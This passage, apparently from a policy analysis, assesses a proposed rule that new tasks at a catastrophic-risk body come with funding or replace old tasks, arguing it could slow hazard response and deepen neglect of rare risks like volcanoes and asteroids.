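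The last safeguard is a rule that every new task must come with its own funding or replace an old task. This would address the growth of unfunded mandates, and it would rule out the Emergency Platform, whose start-up costs would come out of existing budgets. But it would also slow the response to a newly discovered hazard while governments argued about payment, and it would give sponsors a reason to underestimate costs. Replacing tasks is the riskier option for a catastrophic-risk body, because governments would probably drop work on hazards that had not caused a recent disaster, such as volcanoes or asteroids. The rule would speed up the neglect that the body was meant to prevent unless governments first protected a minimum budget for each hazard.
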